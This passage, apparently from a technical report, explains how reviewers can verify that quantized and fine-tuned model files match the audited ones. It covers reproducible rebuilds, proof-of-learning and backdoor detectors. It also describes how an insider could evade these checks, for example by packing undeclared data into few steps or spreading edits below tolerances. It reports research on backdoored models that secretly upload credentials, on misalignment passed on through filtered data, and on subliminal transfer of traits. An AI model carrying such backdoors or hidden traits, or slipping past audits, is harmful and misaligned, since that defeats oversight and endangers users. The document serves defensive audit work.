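Changing the sample text also changes the quantized file. *REAL-Q* (2026), a paper on a newer quantization method, quantized a small Qwen model five times, each with a different random sample from the same collection of articles. A measure of how far each copy's predictions differed from the original model's varied by only about 0.7% of its average. The five copies were therefore about equally good, but a reviewer who drew a new sample could not expect to reproduce the released file.

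The reviewer therefore has to use the engineers' exact calibration file. A reviewer who doubts that this file is harmless can also quantize M₂ with their own calibration file and test whether the two quantized models behave differently.

### Checking only part of a file

Repeating the whole quantization for a very large model takes time, so a reviewer might recompute only a random sample of blocks. The sample will probably catch an alteration that touches many blocks but miss one that touches only a few.

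Suppose someone has altered m of the file's N blocks, and the reviewer recomputes k blocks chosen at random without repeats. The first block is unaltered with probability 1 − m/N, and each later one is slightly less likely to be unaltered if all the earlier ones were. The chance that the reviewer picks only unaltered blocks and misses the change is therefore at most (1 − m/N)ᵏ, which is below e^(−km/N). Setting e^(−km/N) to 0.05 gives k = (N/m) × ln 20, so the reviewer needs to recompute about 3N/m blocks to catch the alteration at least 95% of the time.

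Many llama.cpp formats group weights into superblocks of 256, so a seven-billion-parameter model has about 27 million superblocks. If someone altered 10,000 of them, a reviewer who recomputed about 8,100 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one alteration. If someone altered 100, the reviewer would have to recompute about 810,000 for the same chance, and if someone altered just one, 95% of the file.

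Each sampled superblock also needs a proof that it belongs to the published file. Liu and Tsai put the total for 100 altered superblocks at up to 0.65 gigabytes. If the engineers recorded only a single hash for the source weights, the reviewer must also download all 14 gigabytes of those weights to check the hash, and might as well repeat the whole quantization step.

### If the files can't match exactly

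When the build environment is unknown, as with the older Qwen file, even a faithful rebuild will differ from the released file. The reviewer can still check whether the differences look like ordinary variation between compilers.

Liu and Tsai convert both files back into ordinary numbers and compute Δw, the difference between the two files' values for each weight. They divide its absolute value by σ, the standard deviation of the weights in the same tensor, so that they can compare tensors whose weights differ in typical size. If σ is 0.02 and a weight differs by 0.00028, then |Δw|/σ is 0.014.

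In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 4-bit weights, compiling the quantizer with and without fusing changed only 0.22% of the weights. Most of those changes were small because they came from slight shifts in a block's scale. Someone who alters a stored code has to move the weight by at least one rounding step. For codes picked at random, the median |Δw|/σ was about 0.27, roughly twenty times the median for the unintended differences.

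This suggests counting the weights with |Δw|/σ above 0.1 and dividing by the total number of weights to get the tail fraction. In a tensor of a million weights, 0.22% would be 2,200 changed weights. If 180 of those changed by more than 0.1σ, the tail fraction would be 0.018%, the typical value Liu and Tsai measured for this pair of builds.

To find the smallest detectable alteration, they moved random codes in honest rebuilds by one step. A reviewer who knew that only the fusing setting differed could reliably tell altered tensors from honest ones once 0.02% of the weights had changed. "Reliably" means that in each of five trials, an altered tensor had at least a 99% chance of having a higher tail fraction than an honest one.

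The limit was 0.005% for 5-bit weights and 0.05% for 6-bit weights, whose steps are so small that most one-step changes fall below the 0.1 cutoff.

Other differences between environments make more noise:

| Honest files compared | Weights with \|Δw\|/σ above 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Two arm64 builds, with and without fusing | 0.018% |
| Two arm64 builds, with a calibration file | 0.034% |
| Processor-specific x86 build and the reference build | 0.13% to 0.19% |
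| A published file and a rebuild with the same older release | 0.13% |

A reviewer who doesn't know which environment the engineers used has to allow for all of these. Liu and Tsai set an alarm threshold of 0.19% for the whole model, the highest value among their five calibration pairs. At that threshold, the smallest alteration they always detected was 0.2% of the weights, ten times the figure for a known pair of builds. The model has about 1.1 billion weights in this format, so about 2 million random one-step changes could pass unnoticed, up from about 200,000.

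A few very large changes would barely affect the tail fraction, so Liu and Tsai also look at the largest single change. That change never exceeded 2.36 in honest pairs, and moving one code to the far end of its range gave at least 2.40.

There is little evidence on how often the method raises false alarms. None of the five calibration pairs could set off an alarm, because the threshold was their highest value. The only other honest file tested was the published one in the table, which passed. A single pass is compatible with almost any false-alarm rate, and all six pairs came from a single family of models.

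At the retailer, the obvious way to hide an edit is to make it to M₂ just before quantization and release the result as a rounding of the approved M₂. A small edit changes a weight's code only if it pushes the weight past the midpoint between two codes. If a step is 0.27σ and the edit is about a thousandth of the size of the weights and spread evenly over them, roughly 0.3% of the codes change, which is above even the 0.2% limit.

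An edit ten times smaller would change about 0.03% of the codes. A reviewer who knew the build environment might just notice it, but one who had to allow for several environments would miss it. The released preference-training stages that Shiromani measured fell within this size range and had large effects on behaviour. This estimate ignores changes to the scales, but it is a good reason to record the environment rather than rely on statistics.

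A targeted alteration can be too small to show up in any of these statistics and still change the model's answers. If someone corrupted the weights before quantization, a faithful quantization of them passes every test here, including the exact one.

If nobody can repeat the quantization exactly, which may be true of some methods that run on graphics processors, specialised hardware is another option. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes quantizing the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement about which program it ran. The hardware hashes the source weights and the quantized model, then publishes a signed statement linking the two. The reviewer has to trust the hardware's maker and still has to decide whether the quantization program was acceptable.

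### Why the quantized model needs its own behavioural tests

A file can exactly match the result of repeating the quantization and still contain a broken model. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, another program for running models locally. Seven solved at most 6 of 164 programming problems, although higher-precision versions of the same models worked.

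Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven files from the original weights. Four matched in every tensor on the first attempt, and the fifth matched after Patodiya changed the precision of 32 tensors. All five had been made by faithfully following an honest recipe, but none solved any problems.

The recipe had left out calibration. When Patodiya quantized one of the five again with a calibration file, the score rose from 0 to between 106 and 113, depending on the sample text. The uncalibrated recipe had worked on a smaller model from the same family, so a reviewer who approves a recipe for one model can't assume that it is safe for the next.

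A failure this complete is easy to find. Patodiya's first check used 15 problems, took about 30 seconds per file, and flagged all seven. It would miss a model that codes well but has become slightly worse at honouring refunds.

Quantization can affect safety behaviour in subtler ways, as it did in Kaya's three chat models. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) warns that ordinary disturbances such as rounding may weaken safety training. *Q-realign* (2026) uses the same sensitivity by tuning the quantization settings to restore safety behaviour that a fine-tune had damaged. An insider could presumably choose settings that weaken this behaviour instead, and rebuilding with the recorded settings would still produce a matching file.

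In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) argues that an evaluation is valid only for the file it was run on. In Ferrara's tests, quantized models still refused harmful requests and chose unbiased answers to multiple-choice questions. But about a quarter of their answers to open-ended questions contained stereotypes, as judged by another model.

This is weak evidence that quantization caused the stereotypes, because their rate stayed between about 24% and 27% across levels of compression, and Ferrara doubts that heavier compression reliably makes the stereotyping worse. The finding is better evidence that short tests can miss what a model does in a longer answer. A model that talks customers out of refunds would probably do so over several messages, so a short test could miss that too.

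The retailer's reviewer should therefore run the refund tests on M₃ itself and include whole conversations. If M₃ handles refunds worse than M₂ and the rebuilt file matches, the cause lies in the rounding, the recipe or the calibration file, and the engineers can try different settings. The reviewer should also examine M₂ more closely, in case someone prepared its weights so that the model misbehaves only after rounding.

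## Checking that the recorded fine-tuning was the one carried out

Once the reviewer has matched M₃ to the recorded quantization, a covert edit could still be in M₁ or M₂, which came from training. The reviewer needs to know whether the recorded data and recipe, applied to M₀, produce M₁. Checking this is harder than repeating a quantization. A quantizer handles each block of weights once, so a rounding difference in one block doesn't spread to the others. Training takes thousands of steps, each starting from the weights the previous step produced, so a tiny early difference affects every later step.

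### Why two honest runs differ

In each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and calculates how the model's error on them would change if each weight changed (the gradient). It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. With 40,000 support conversations in batches of 16, one pass over the retailer's data takes 2,500 steps.

Some of the variation between runs comes from deliberate randomness, such as shuffling the data. The program gets its random numbers from a generator that starts from a seed. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same seed produces different sequences on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU) and an Apple GPU. The order of the data can also depend on how many machines share the work.

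The rest comes from rounding, which also made the recomputed calibration file differ from the original. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small units and then combines their results, and different GPUs split it differently. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each addition rounds back down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Every training step computes such sums in each of its matrix multiplications.

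In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained an image classifier and fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Repeated runs on one type of GPU gave identical weights. Runs on different types drifted further and further apart, even with the same software, seed and data order. Changing the data order made the weights differ even more, so a reviewer who lacks the original seed can't expect even a near match.

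### Removing the differences

The simplest remedy is to use the same type of GPU as the engineers used and turn on the software's deterministic mode, which fixes the order of the sums on that hardware. *DASH* (2026) reports that this mode can cut training throughput by up to 37.9%, though better scheduling recovers part of the loss.

This would probably be practical for the retailer. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,048 examples in 62.8 seconds. At that rate, one pass over 40,000 conversations of similar length would take about 20 minutes, or 33 with the worst slowdown reported in *DASH*. A reviewer with the weights and the right GPU could repeat the whole fine-tune and compare hashes.

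If the final hashes differ, the reviewer can find the step where the runs diverged. In the scheme that Srivastava and colleagues use, both sides save hashes of the weights during training and compare those from the middle of the run. If they match, the runs diverged in the second half; otherwise, they diverged in the first. Repeating this halves the range each time, so 12 comparisons are enough to find the first step that differs among 2,500. The reviewer can then read the 16 conversations that the engineers recorded for that step.

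A safety patch that uses reinforcement learning is harder to repeat, because the model generates its own training text and that generation must be repeatable too. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the first software to make generation repeatable lost about 61.5% of its throughput. A later version cut the overhead to about 34%, and its developers extended it to fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

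Deterministic mode isn't enough to reproduce training exactly if the reviewer has a different type of GPU. Srivastava and colleagues had the trainer compute at higher precision than necessary, round after each operation, and log the direction of rounding whenever a result was close to the boundary between two values. The auditor then used the log to round the same way. This gave exact matches across all three types of GPU they tested, and training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long.

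Donaghy and colleagues instead rewrote the operations so that every supported processor adds in the same order and computes each random number directly from the seed and that number's position in the sequence. They used this software to train Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, and published its training data and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay any of the roughly 81,000 training steps on a consumer GPU, or even an ordinary processor, and check that the result matches bit for bit. Training with this software ran about a fifth as fast as with standard software.

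### Accepting a close match

The other remedy is to let the two results differ slightly. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia et al. (2021) proposed that trainers save regular checkpoints and a list of the batches used between them. A verifier reruns the training between some of the checkpoints and accepts each segment if the recomputed weights are within a set distance of the saved ones. They argued that forging such a record would take at least as much work as honest training.

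*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes attacks that produce false training records with little computation. It adds that fixing the systemic weaknesses identified in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) will require a better understanding of optimization. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains one kind of forgery, in which the false record reaches the same final weights through a different set of examples. A trainer could use such a record to deny having used some of the real data.

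*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes a method that countered several known attacks, partly by testing whether the model had briefly memorised the examples it was supposed to have just seen. This test works better for confirming declared data than for detecting undeclared data, which is what an insider would add. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that the method could not reliably detect such additions.

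Liu and Sharma's system takes a fingerprint of the weights at every training step, adds it to a signed log, and replays a random 1% of the steps. Training took at most 1.19 times as long with this system for models of up to two billion parameters. They report near-certain detection of any amount of undeclared data large enough to poison a model, but they spread that data evenly over the run.

An insider might pack undeclared data into fewer training steps to avoid detection. Suppose someone at the retailer trains on 300 undeclared conversations. If they put one in each of 300 steps, a 1% replay has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95% chance of hitting at least one of those steps, but the chance falls to 17% if they pack the conversations into 19 steps. The system also relies on the trainer being unable to alter or imitate an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's own machine.

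Other recent methods apply the tolerance to much smaller parts of the computation. *PoTS* (2025) checks individual training steps and sets its tolerance from the spread among the auditor's own randomised runs. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each kind of operation.

Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace these checks without revealing the weights or data, but they remain slow. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that training is harder to prove than ordinary use of a model because the proof must also cover gradients, random sampling and the optimizer's state (the running averages that help set the size of each update). Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes for one training step on 16 images. Their own replay method took 6 seconds for training and another 6 for auditing.

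### Auditing a run without seeing the weights

Jin and colleagues designed their system, AFTUNE, for customers who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model but never see its weights. The retailer would be in this position if its base model belonged to another company.

The provider first publishes a hash of the base model, before agreeing to any particular job, and the customer hashes its own training data.

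The provider trains on ordinary GPUs and divides the run into a grid of model layers by training steps. The Llama model has 32 layers, and 2,048 examples in batches of 16 take 128 steps. If each block covers 4 layers and 8 steps, the grid has 8 × 16 = 128 blocks. The provider saves the activations and gradients that cross the edges of each block, and the weights and optimizer state at regular intervals. It sends hashes of the values at every edge to the customer.

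After training, the customer chooses some blocks to check. A trusted execution environment on the provider's premises loads the saved values for a chosen block, checks them against the hashes, and repeats the computation. It divides the size of the difference between the new and saved results by the size of the saved results, and rejects the block if the ratio exceeds a tolerance, τ. For example, a difference of size 0.1 in results of size 200 gives a ratio of 0.0005. The customer learns whether the block passed but never sees the weights.

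The customer can catch false values even though the provider computes the hashes. Each block's inputs are its neighbours' outputs, and its starting weights are the final weights from the previous group of steps, so a false value has to break this chain somewhere. The block where it breaks will fail if the customer checks it, and the provider has to submit all the hashes before it learns which blocks the customer will choose.

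With blocks of 4 layers and 8 steps, recording slowed the Llama run by 21% and produced 146 gigabytes of data for 2,048 examples. The retailer's 40,000 conversations would need about 2.9 terabytes. Training a LoRA adapter instead would reduce the storage by only about a fifth, because activations and gradients take up most of the space. Checking one block took 48 seconds.

### What the audit catches

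Jin and colleagues calculated the chance of detection from the smallest number of blocks that each kind of tampering has to touch. These are some of their figures for the Llama model with 128 blocks:

| Tampering | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping half of the steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Replacing 10% of the examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Replacing 10% of the examples | 10%, all at the model's input | 97.8% |
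| Altering 10% of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

Skipping half of the steps affects 64 blocks, so even a small sample will almost certainly include one of them. Someone who replaces a tenth of the examples can confine them to 2 of the 16 blocks at the model's input. The 97.8% figure appears to assume that the customer uses all of its roughly 13 checks on those 16 blocks. Altering the weights at a single step may affect only one block, in which case the chance of detection equals the share of blocks checked.

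At the retailer, 300 undeclared conversations could fit into 3 of about 313 input blocks. Checking a random 10% of those blocks would catch the undeclared conversations only about 27% of the time. Checking all 313 would take about 4.2 hours, and the customer can split the work among several machines. Checking all 2,500 or so blocks in the grid, to catch a change to the weights at any single step, would take about 34 hours. A reviewer who has the weights would do better to repeat the run on a GPU.

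### False alarms and the numerical tolerance

Most of these checks should never flag an honest provider because they don't depend on a measured quantity. Swapped data doesn't match the customer's hash, skipped steps leave no genuine results to hash, and a smaller substitute model has matrices of the wrong dimensions. Jin and colleagues therefore put the false-positive rate for these kinds of tampering at zero by construction. As with repeated quantization, the zero rate holds only if the record is complete.

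Detecting altered weights requires deciding how large a difference to allow. The protected processor rounds differently from the GPU that did the training, so even honest results differ slightly. If the threshold τ is too low, honest runs fail, and if it is too high, small edits pass.

To see whether a safe value exists, Jin and colleagues searched for the smallest weight changes that would plant a backdoor or force a wrong answer on a single example. The changes had to be orders of magnitude larger than the rounding error. Two published methods for planting backdoors also caused large deviations. Jin and colleagues conclude that false alarms are unlikely, but they don't report how often honest blocks exceed a given τ. Their tests also provide little evidence about edited goals, which may need changes of a different size.

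The simulated attackers changed all the weights at once, but an insider could spread an edit over the run. Each group of steps starts from the saved weights, so small deviations that pass in one group carry over to the next. The preference-training stages that Shiromani measured moved the weights by at most a thousandth of their size. An edit that large, spread over 313 groups of steps, would move the weights by only about 3 millionths of their size per group. Whether it would pass depends on τ, but a bit-for-bit comparison would reject any deviation.

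Low numerical precision can also make a tolerance useless. When Jin and colleagues applied their method to the answers a model gives after training, the 16-bit rounding errors were often about as large as the changes an attacker needed. With 32-bit numbers, the errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller and easy to tell apart from an attacker's changes.

### When the approved data contains the hidden lesson

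Fully verifying the run rules out edits made outside it, such as undeclared data or weights changed by hand. It can't reveal the 300 refund conversations if an insider included them in the recorded dataset, so someone still has to read the dataset and notice them.

Reading the data may not be enough, because a model can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't in the right format and trained a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. The student chose owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

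Training on a model's filtered outputs can also pass on worse traits. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned. They then had it solve school maths problems and kept only solutions that reached the correct answer and that another model judged harmless. A student trained on these solutions gave misaligned answers to about 8% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers. Some of its answers recommended murder. Neither human inspection nor a language model reliably found traces of the traits in the filtered data.

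A little algebra helps to explain how this can happen. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on some set of prompts respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then shift by about Jd. A student that takes one small step towards imitating those outputs moves its own weights by εJᵀJd, where ε is the step size. The overlap between the two moves is

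d · (εJᵀJd) = ε‖Jd‖²

which can't be negative. The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, except in the special case where the overlap is zero, whatever the prompts are about. This result covers only a single small step, so it doesn't determine how strongly a trait will come through after full training.

The argument applies only to models with a shared starting point, and in the experiments traits rarely passed between models with different bases. This gives the retailer limited reassurance if an earlier version of its own model wrote some of the training conversations. If someone had tampered with that version, its replies about delivery times might pass on a reluctance to grant refunds without mentioning refunds. Cloud and colleagues leave open which complex traits can spread this way.

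Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with a rank-32 adapter but only to 22.0% at rank 256, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also mostly vanished when the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) differed between training and testing. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes a stronger version that alters the teacher's activations directly, and this version worked with full fine-tuning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the ordinary effect in all eight new tasks it tested, using LoRA. A customer-service model may run with the same system prompt it had in training, so the retailer can't rely on a mismatch for protection.

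Hashing the training text may not cover everything that shapes the model. In reinforcement learning, a second model, the judge, often scores the answers of the model being trained, the student. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a judge's hidden preference can reach the student through these scores alone, although the student trains only on its own text. They detected no transfer when they gave the same preference to a different judge model or used different data to instill it. The engineers should therefore record hashes of any judge, its scores, and any models that wrote or edited the training examples.

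Cleaning the data only partly prevents hidden traits from passing to the trained model. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that traits often survived paraphrasing, though a modified training method reduced the transfer. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* reports a method that can identify and prevent the transfer without harming performance on the intended task. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden preferences in harmless-looking data can carry over between model families and survive screening, and recommends auditing the trained model as well.

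## Learning the normal size of a change from simulated clean updates

A reviewer may be unable to repeat a training run exactly, perhaps because the engineers used another type of GPU or lost the random seed. The reviewer can instead run similar clean updates and measure how much they usually change the model. The spread of those changes is the clean-update baseline. A candidate that differs from its reference checkpoint by much more than the clean updates do deserves a closer look.

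A baseline can also reveal tampering in the approved dataset, which exact repetition can't. If an insider hid 300 invented refund conversations in that dataset, repeating the run would reproduce the tampered model. For the baseline, the reviewer can instead draw conversations straight from the retailer's support system, which never contained the invented ones. The candidate may then stand out from the baseline models, although 300 conversations among 40,000 may not change it enough.

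### Fifteen simulated updates

*Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) introduces MIST, a method built on this idea, and tests it on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The backdoors came from doctored pictures in the fine-tuning data. MIST needs a trusted reference model, that model's training data and some clean test pictures, but not the trigger or any doctored pictures.

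MIST splits the trusted training data into two halves, trains a network from scratch on one half, and fine-tunes it on the other. The fine-tuning simulates a clean update, because all the data is trusted. Pasini and colleagues did this 15 times with different splits.

MIST next measures how much each update changed the network's activations. It compares histograms of the activations rather than individual neurons, because two networks trained on the same data can reach the same accuracy with quite different values in each neuron. For each class, it collects the values that a late layer computes for the test pictures the network assigns to that class. It scales these values to lie between −1 and 1, sorts them into bins, and records the share in each bin. A histogram doesn't depend on which neuron produced which value, so swapping two neurons, as in the earlier toy network, would leave it unchanged.

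For each class, MIST compares the histograms from before and after the update:

d = √( Σ (p_b − q_b)² )

Here p_b and q_b are the shares of values in bin b before and after. If three bins hold 20%, 50% and 30% of the values before an update and 25%, 40% and 35% after it, the distance is √(0.05² + 0.10² + 0.05²), or about 0.12. A classifier with ten classes gives ten distances per update, so 15 clean updates give a table of 150 distances.

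### Scoring a candidate

From this table, MIST calculates the average distance for each class, μ, and a covariance matrix, Σ. The matrix records how much each distance varies between clean updates and which distances tend to rise and fall together. The reviewer then measures the candidate's own list of distances, x, and works out the squared Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

With a single class, D² is the square of the number of standard deviations between the candidate and the average. With several classes, it also depends on whether the distances have changed in their usual proportions.

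Two classes are enough to show this. Imagine that the retailer has a small classifier that sorts messages into refund requests and delivery questions. In clean updates, the distance for each class averages 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the two distances have a correlation of 0.8. If u and v are the candidate's deviations from the two averages, in standard deviations, the formula becomes

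D² = (u² − 1.6uv + v²) / 0.36

| Candidate | Refund distance | Delivery distance | u | v | D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.15 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| B | 0.14 | 0.06 | 2 | −2 | 40.0 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.02 | −4 | −4 | 17.8 |

MIST takes its alarm threshold from the chi-squared distribution, which describes the sum of several squared bell-curve variables. If clean distances follow a bell curve, D² for two classes exceeds −2 ln 0.001, or 13.8, in 0.1% of clean updates. MIST would therefore pass A and flag B and C. Candidate A changed more than B overall, but its two distances rose together, as they usually do. In B, the refund distance was unusually large and the delivery distance unusually small, a combination that is rare in clean updates.

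Candidate C changed much less than a normal update would change it, and D² measures deviation in either direction. An honest engineer who lowered the learning rate could therefore set off the alarm.

Fifteen updates are also very few for estimating Σ, which has 55 separate entries with ten classes. With 43 classes, as in one of the datasets that Pasini and colleagues used, the matrix estimated from 15 updates can't be inverted. MIST therefore applies Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix with a simpler one that has no correlations. The blend can always be inverted, but the chi-squared threshold is then only approximate.

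The threshold assumes that μ and Σ are known exactly, but both are estimated from 15 updates. Without shrinkage, Hotelling's standard correction for this puts the real false-positive rate at about 1.4% for two classes and above 50% for ten. Shrinkage presumably removes much of this error, but the remaining rate can't be calculated from a formula, so it has to be measured by testing honest models.

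### Results after one update

Pasini and colleagues used four image datasets, eight kinds of backdoor attack and ResNet18, a small standard image classifier. Some attacks stamp a visible patch on the picture, and others add faint waves or reflections or warp it slightly. They repeated everything ten times with different splits of the data, so each dataset had 80 backdoored models. For each dataset, the same ten honest models appear to have been the comparison for all eight attacks.

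They ran one test after a single update and another after a further clean update:

| Dataset | Classes | Backdoored models caught, one update | Honest models flagged, one update | Backdoored models caught, further update | Honest models flagged, further update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 10 | 77 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 76 of 80 | 1 of 10 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 72 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 77 of 80 | 2 of 10 |
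| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 80 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 10 |
| CelebA (faces) | 8 | 57 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 64 of 80 | 1 of 10 |

After one update, MIST's average accuracy was 0.95, with clean and backdoored models weighted equally. It made no mistakes on the clean models and detected 286 of the 320 backdoored ones, or 89%. The face dataset was the hardest, probably because the pictures vary so much that clean updates also differ more from each other. The hardest attack overall was the one that adds faint waves, which MIST detected in 30 of 40 models.

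Three older detectors scored between 0.64 and 0.75 on the same models. Each examines one model on its own and tries to reconstruct the trigger or find signs of it inside the network. One of them flagged seven of the ten honest traffic-sign models. Pasini and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the older detectors don't have a trusted earlier version of the model. But it suggests how much a reviewer gains from having one.

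The backdoors changed the histograms even though they were inactive, as the test pictures contained no triggers. This is encouraging for detecting edited goals, which may also show little in ordinary tests. The evidence is indirect, though, because all eight attacks train the classifier to mislabel pictures with a trigger, and an image classifier has nothing much like a goal.

### When the baseline goes stale

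For the second test, Pasini and colleagues fine-tuned the model once more on clean data before creating the honest and backdoored versions, but kept the old baseline. Average accuracy fell to 0.89. MIST flagged six of the 40 honest models, or 15%, with a threshold meant to flag 0.1%. (The column headings in the published table are out of order. Read literally, they would mean that MIST flagged eight or nine of every ten honest models, but nearly all the accuracies printed beside them fit only one or two.)

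MIST also detected slightly more of the backdoored models, 297 of 320. Both results make sense if the extra update raised the scores of honest and backdoored models alike. The baseline described only the first update after training.

In the retailer's two-class example, a reviewer who keeps comparing new releases with the original checkpoint can soon get a false alarm. Suppose each clean update moves both distances by 0.10 in a direction unrelated to the last. After two updates the total is about 0.10 × √2 = 0.141, which gives a D² of 4.8. After three it is 0.173, and D² is 14.9, which is high enough to set off the alarm. If the updates all push the model the same way, as successive fine-tunes on support conversations might, the second release sets it off.

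Pasini and colleagues recommend recomputing the baseline when new clean data becomes available, and leave long sequences of updates as an open question. A reviewer can check earlier whether the baseline still fits by running and scoring one or two fresh honest updates from the current model. When a baseline fits, D² averages roughly the number of classes, so values near 2 would be normal for the retailer's classifier and values near 10 would be a reason to rebuild the baseline. Any change to the training recipe, such as a different learning rate or a much larger dataset, is also a reason to rebuild it, whatever the scores are.

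Rebuilding can hide a covert edit that slipped into the last release. Once that release becomes the new reference checkpoint, both versions in every later comparison contain the edit, so it no longer shows up as a difference. This is another reason to compare each candidate with the original checkpoint as well as with the last release. The comparison with the original needs its own baseline, built from simulated sequences with the same number of updates as separate the candidate from the original.

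### How much two honest runs of a language model differ

ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, so training it from scratch 15 times takes little compute. Doing the same with a large language model to check one update would be impractical, but the reviewer only needs to repeat the fine-tune, because the trusted reference checkpoint already exists. Language models also have no short list of classes, so a reviewer might group test prompts by topic and make a histogram for each topic.

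The spread between honest runs limits how small an edit the reviewer can notice. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) measured this spread for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Chen, Le and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. For each version of the model, they listed the 10,000 pairs of features most strongly active together. The distance between two versions was the number of pairs on only one list, divided by the number on at least one list.

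The original model was fine-tuned with LoRA on examples of using software tools, in several runs with different seeds. The fine-tuned models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the original model and 0.034 to 0.038 from each other. So two clean runs were more than half as far from each other as they were from the original. The proportions were similar for a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B.

The problem was worse with preference training. After 29 steps of DPO, the models were almost as far from each other (0.030 to 0.033) as from the original (0.032 to 0.036). The retailer's safety patch might use DPO. If it does, this measure would barely distinguish a clean patch from the variation between runs, and a covert edit of similar size made during the patch would be even harder to detect.

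Test scores also vary between runs. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compared five seeds on standard language tasks and reports a variance in accuracy of 18.2 on one of them, a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed produced about twice the variation expected from the limited number of test questions. Earlier, the retailer's engineers allowed the refund rate to move by 2 points. If honest runs of their fine-tune vary by more than that, the tolerance is too tight no matter how many requests the test includes.

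The reviewer also has to measure every model on the same type of GPU. When Chen and colleagues analysed the same model on a different type, the result changed by about as much as it did when they changed the training seed. In an earlier version of their work, this variation made longer DPO training appear to leave a clearer mark. The trend disappeared when they redid all the measurements on one type of GPU, and they withdrew the claim.

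### One honest run as the yardstick

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) applied a simple baseline to two backdoored language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models act as software assistants, but secretly upload the user's credentials once the date in their instructions reaches 2026. For each size, the team also trained an honest model with the same recipe and conversations, but without the poisoned copies, and measured how far the honest and backdoored models had each moved from the original.

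For the weights, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. It compares the share of numbers below each value in two sets and takes the largest difference. If 50.0% of the original weights in a matrix are below zero and 50.4% of the new ones are, and the gap is smaller everywhere else, the statistic is 0.004. They took the largest statistic across the matrices they measured. For activations, they ran 500 prompts without the trigger and calculated how far the distribution of values at one layer had shifted.

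| Model | Measure | Honest | Backdoored | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Weights | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| 4 billion | Activations | 5,877 | 6,136 | 1.04 |
| 8 billion | Weights | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |
| 8 billion | Activations | 7,521 | 9,021 | 1.20 |

The backdoored models changed more than the honest ones on every measure, though the difference in activations was very small for the 4-billion-parameter model. Part of the gap in the weights came from longer training. The backdoored models trained for 398 steps and the honest ones for 200, because the poisoned dataset was about twice as large. When Pallakonda and colleagues compared the models after the same number of steps, the ratios for the weights fell to 1.95 and 1.25.

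A ratio of 1.20 or 1.25 means little unless we know how much two honest runs differ, and there was only one honest run for each model size. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest flagging a model if the ratio exceeds 1.3 for weights or 1.15 for activations, but they chose these thresholds after seeing the results and call them "a point estimate rather than a calibrated noise floor". After equal numbers of steps, the 8-billion model would fail only the activation test and the 4-billion model only the weight test. A few more honest runs could easily have changed either threshold.

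The backdoor was also easier to detect because about half of the training conversations were poisoned. At the retailer, the poisoned share would be 0.7% (300 of 40,300 conversations). If the extra movement shrank in proportion, it would be far too small to detect with either measure.

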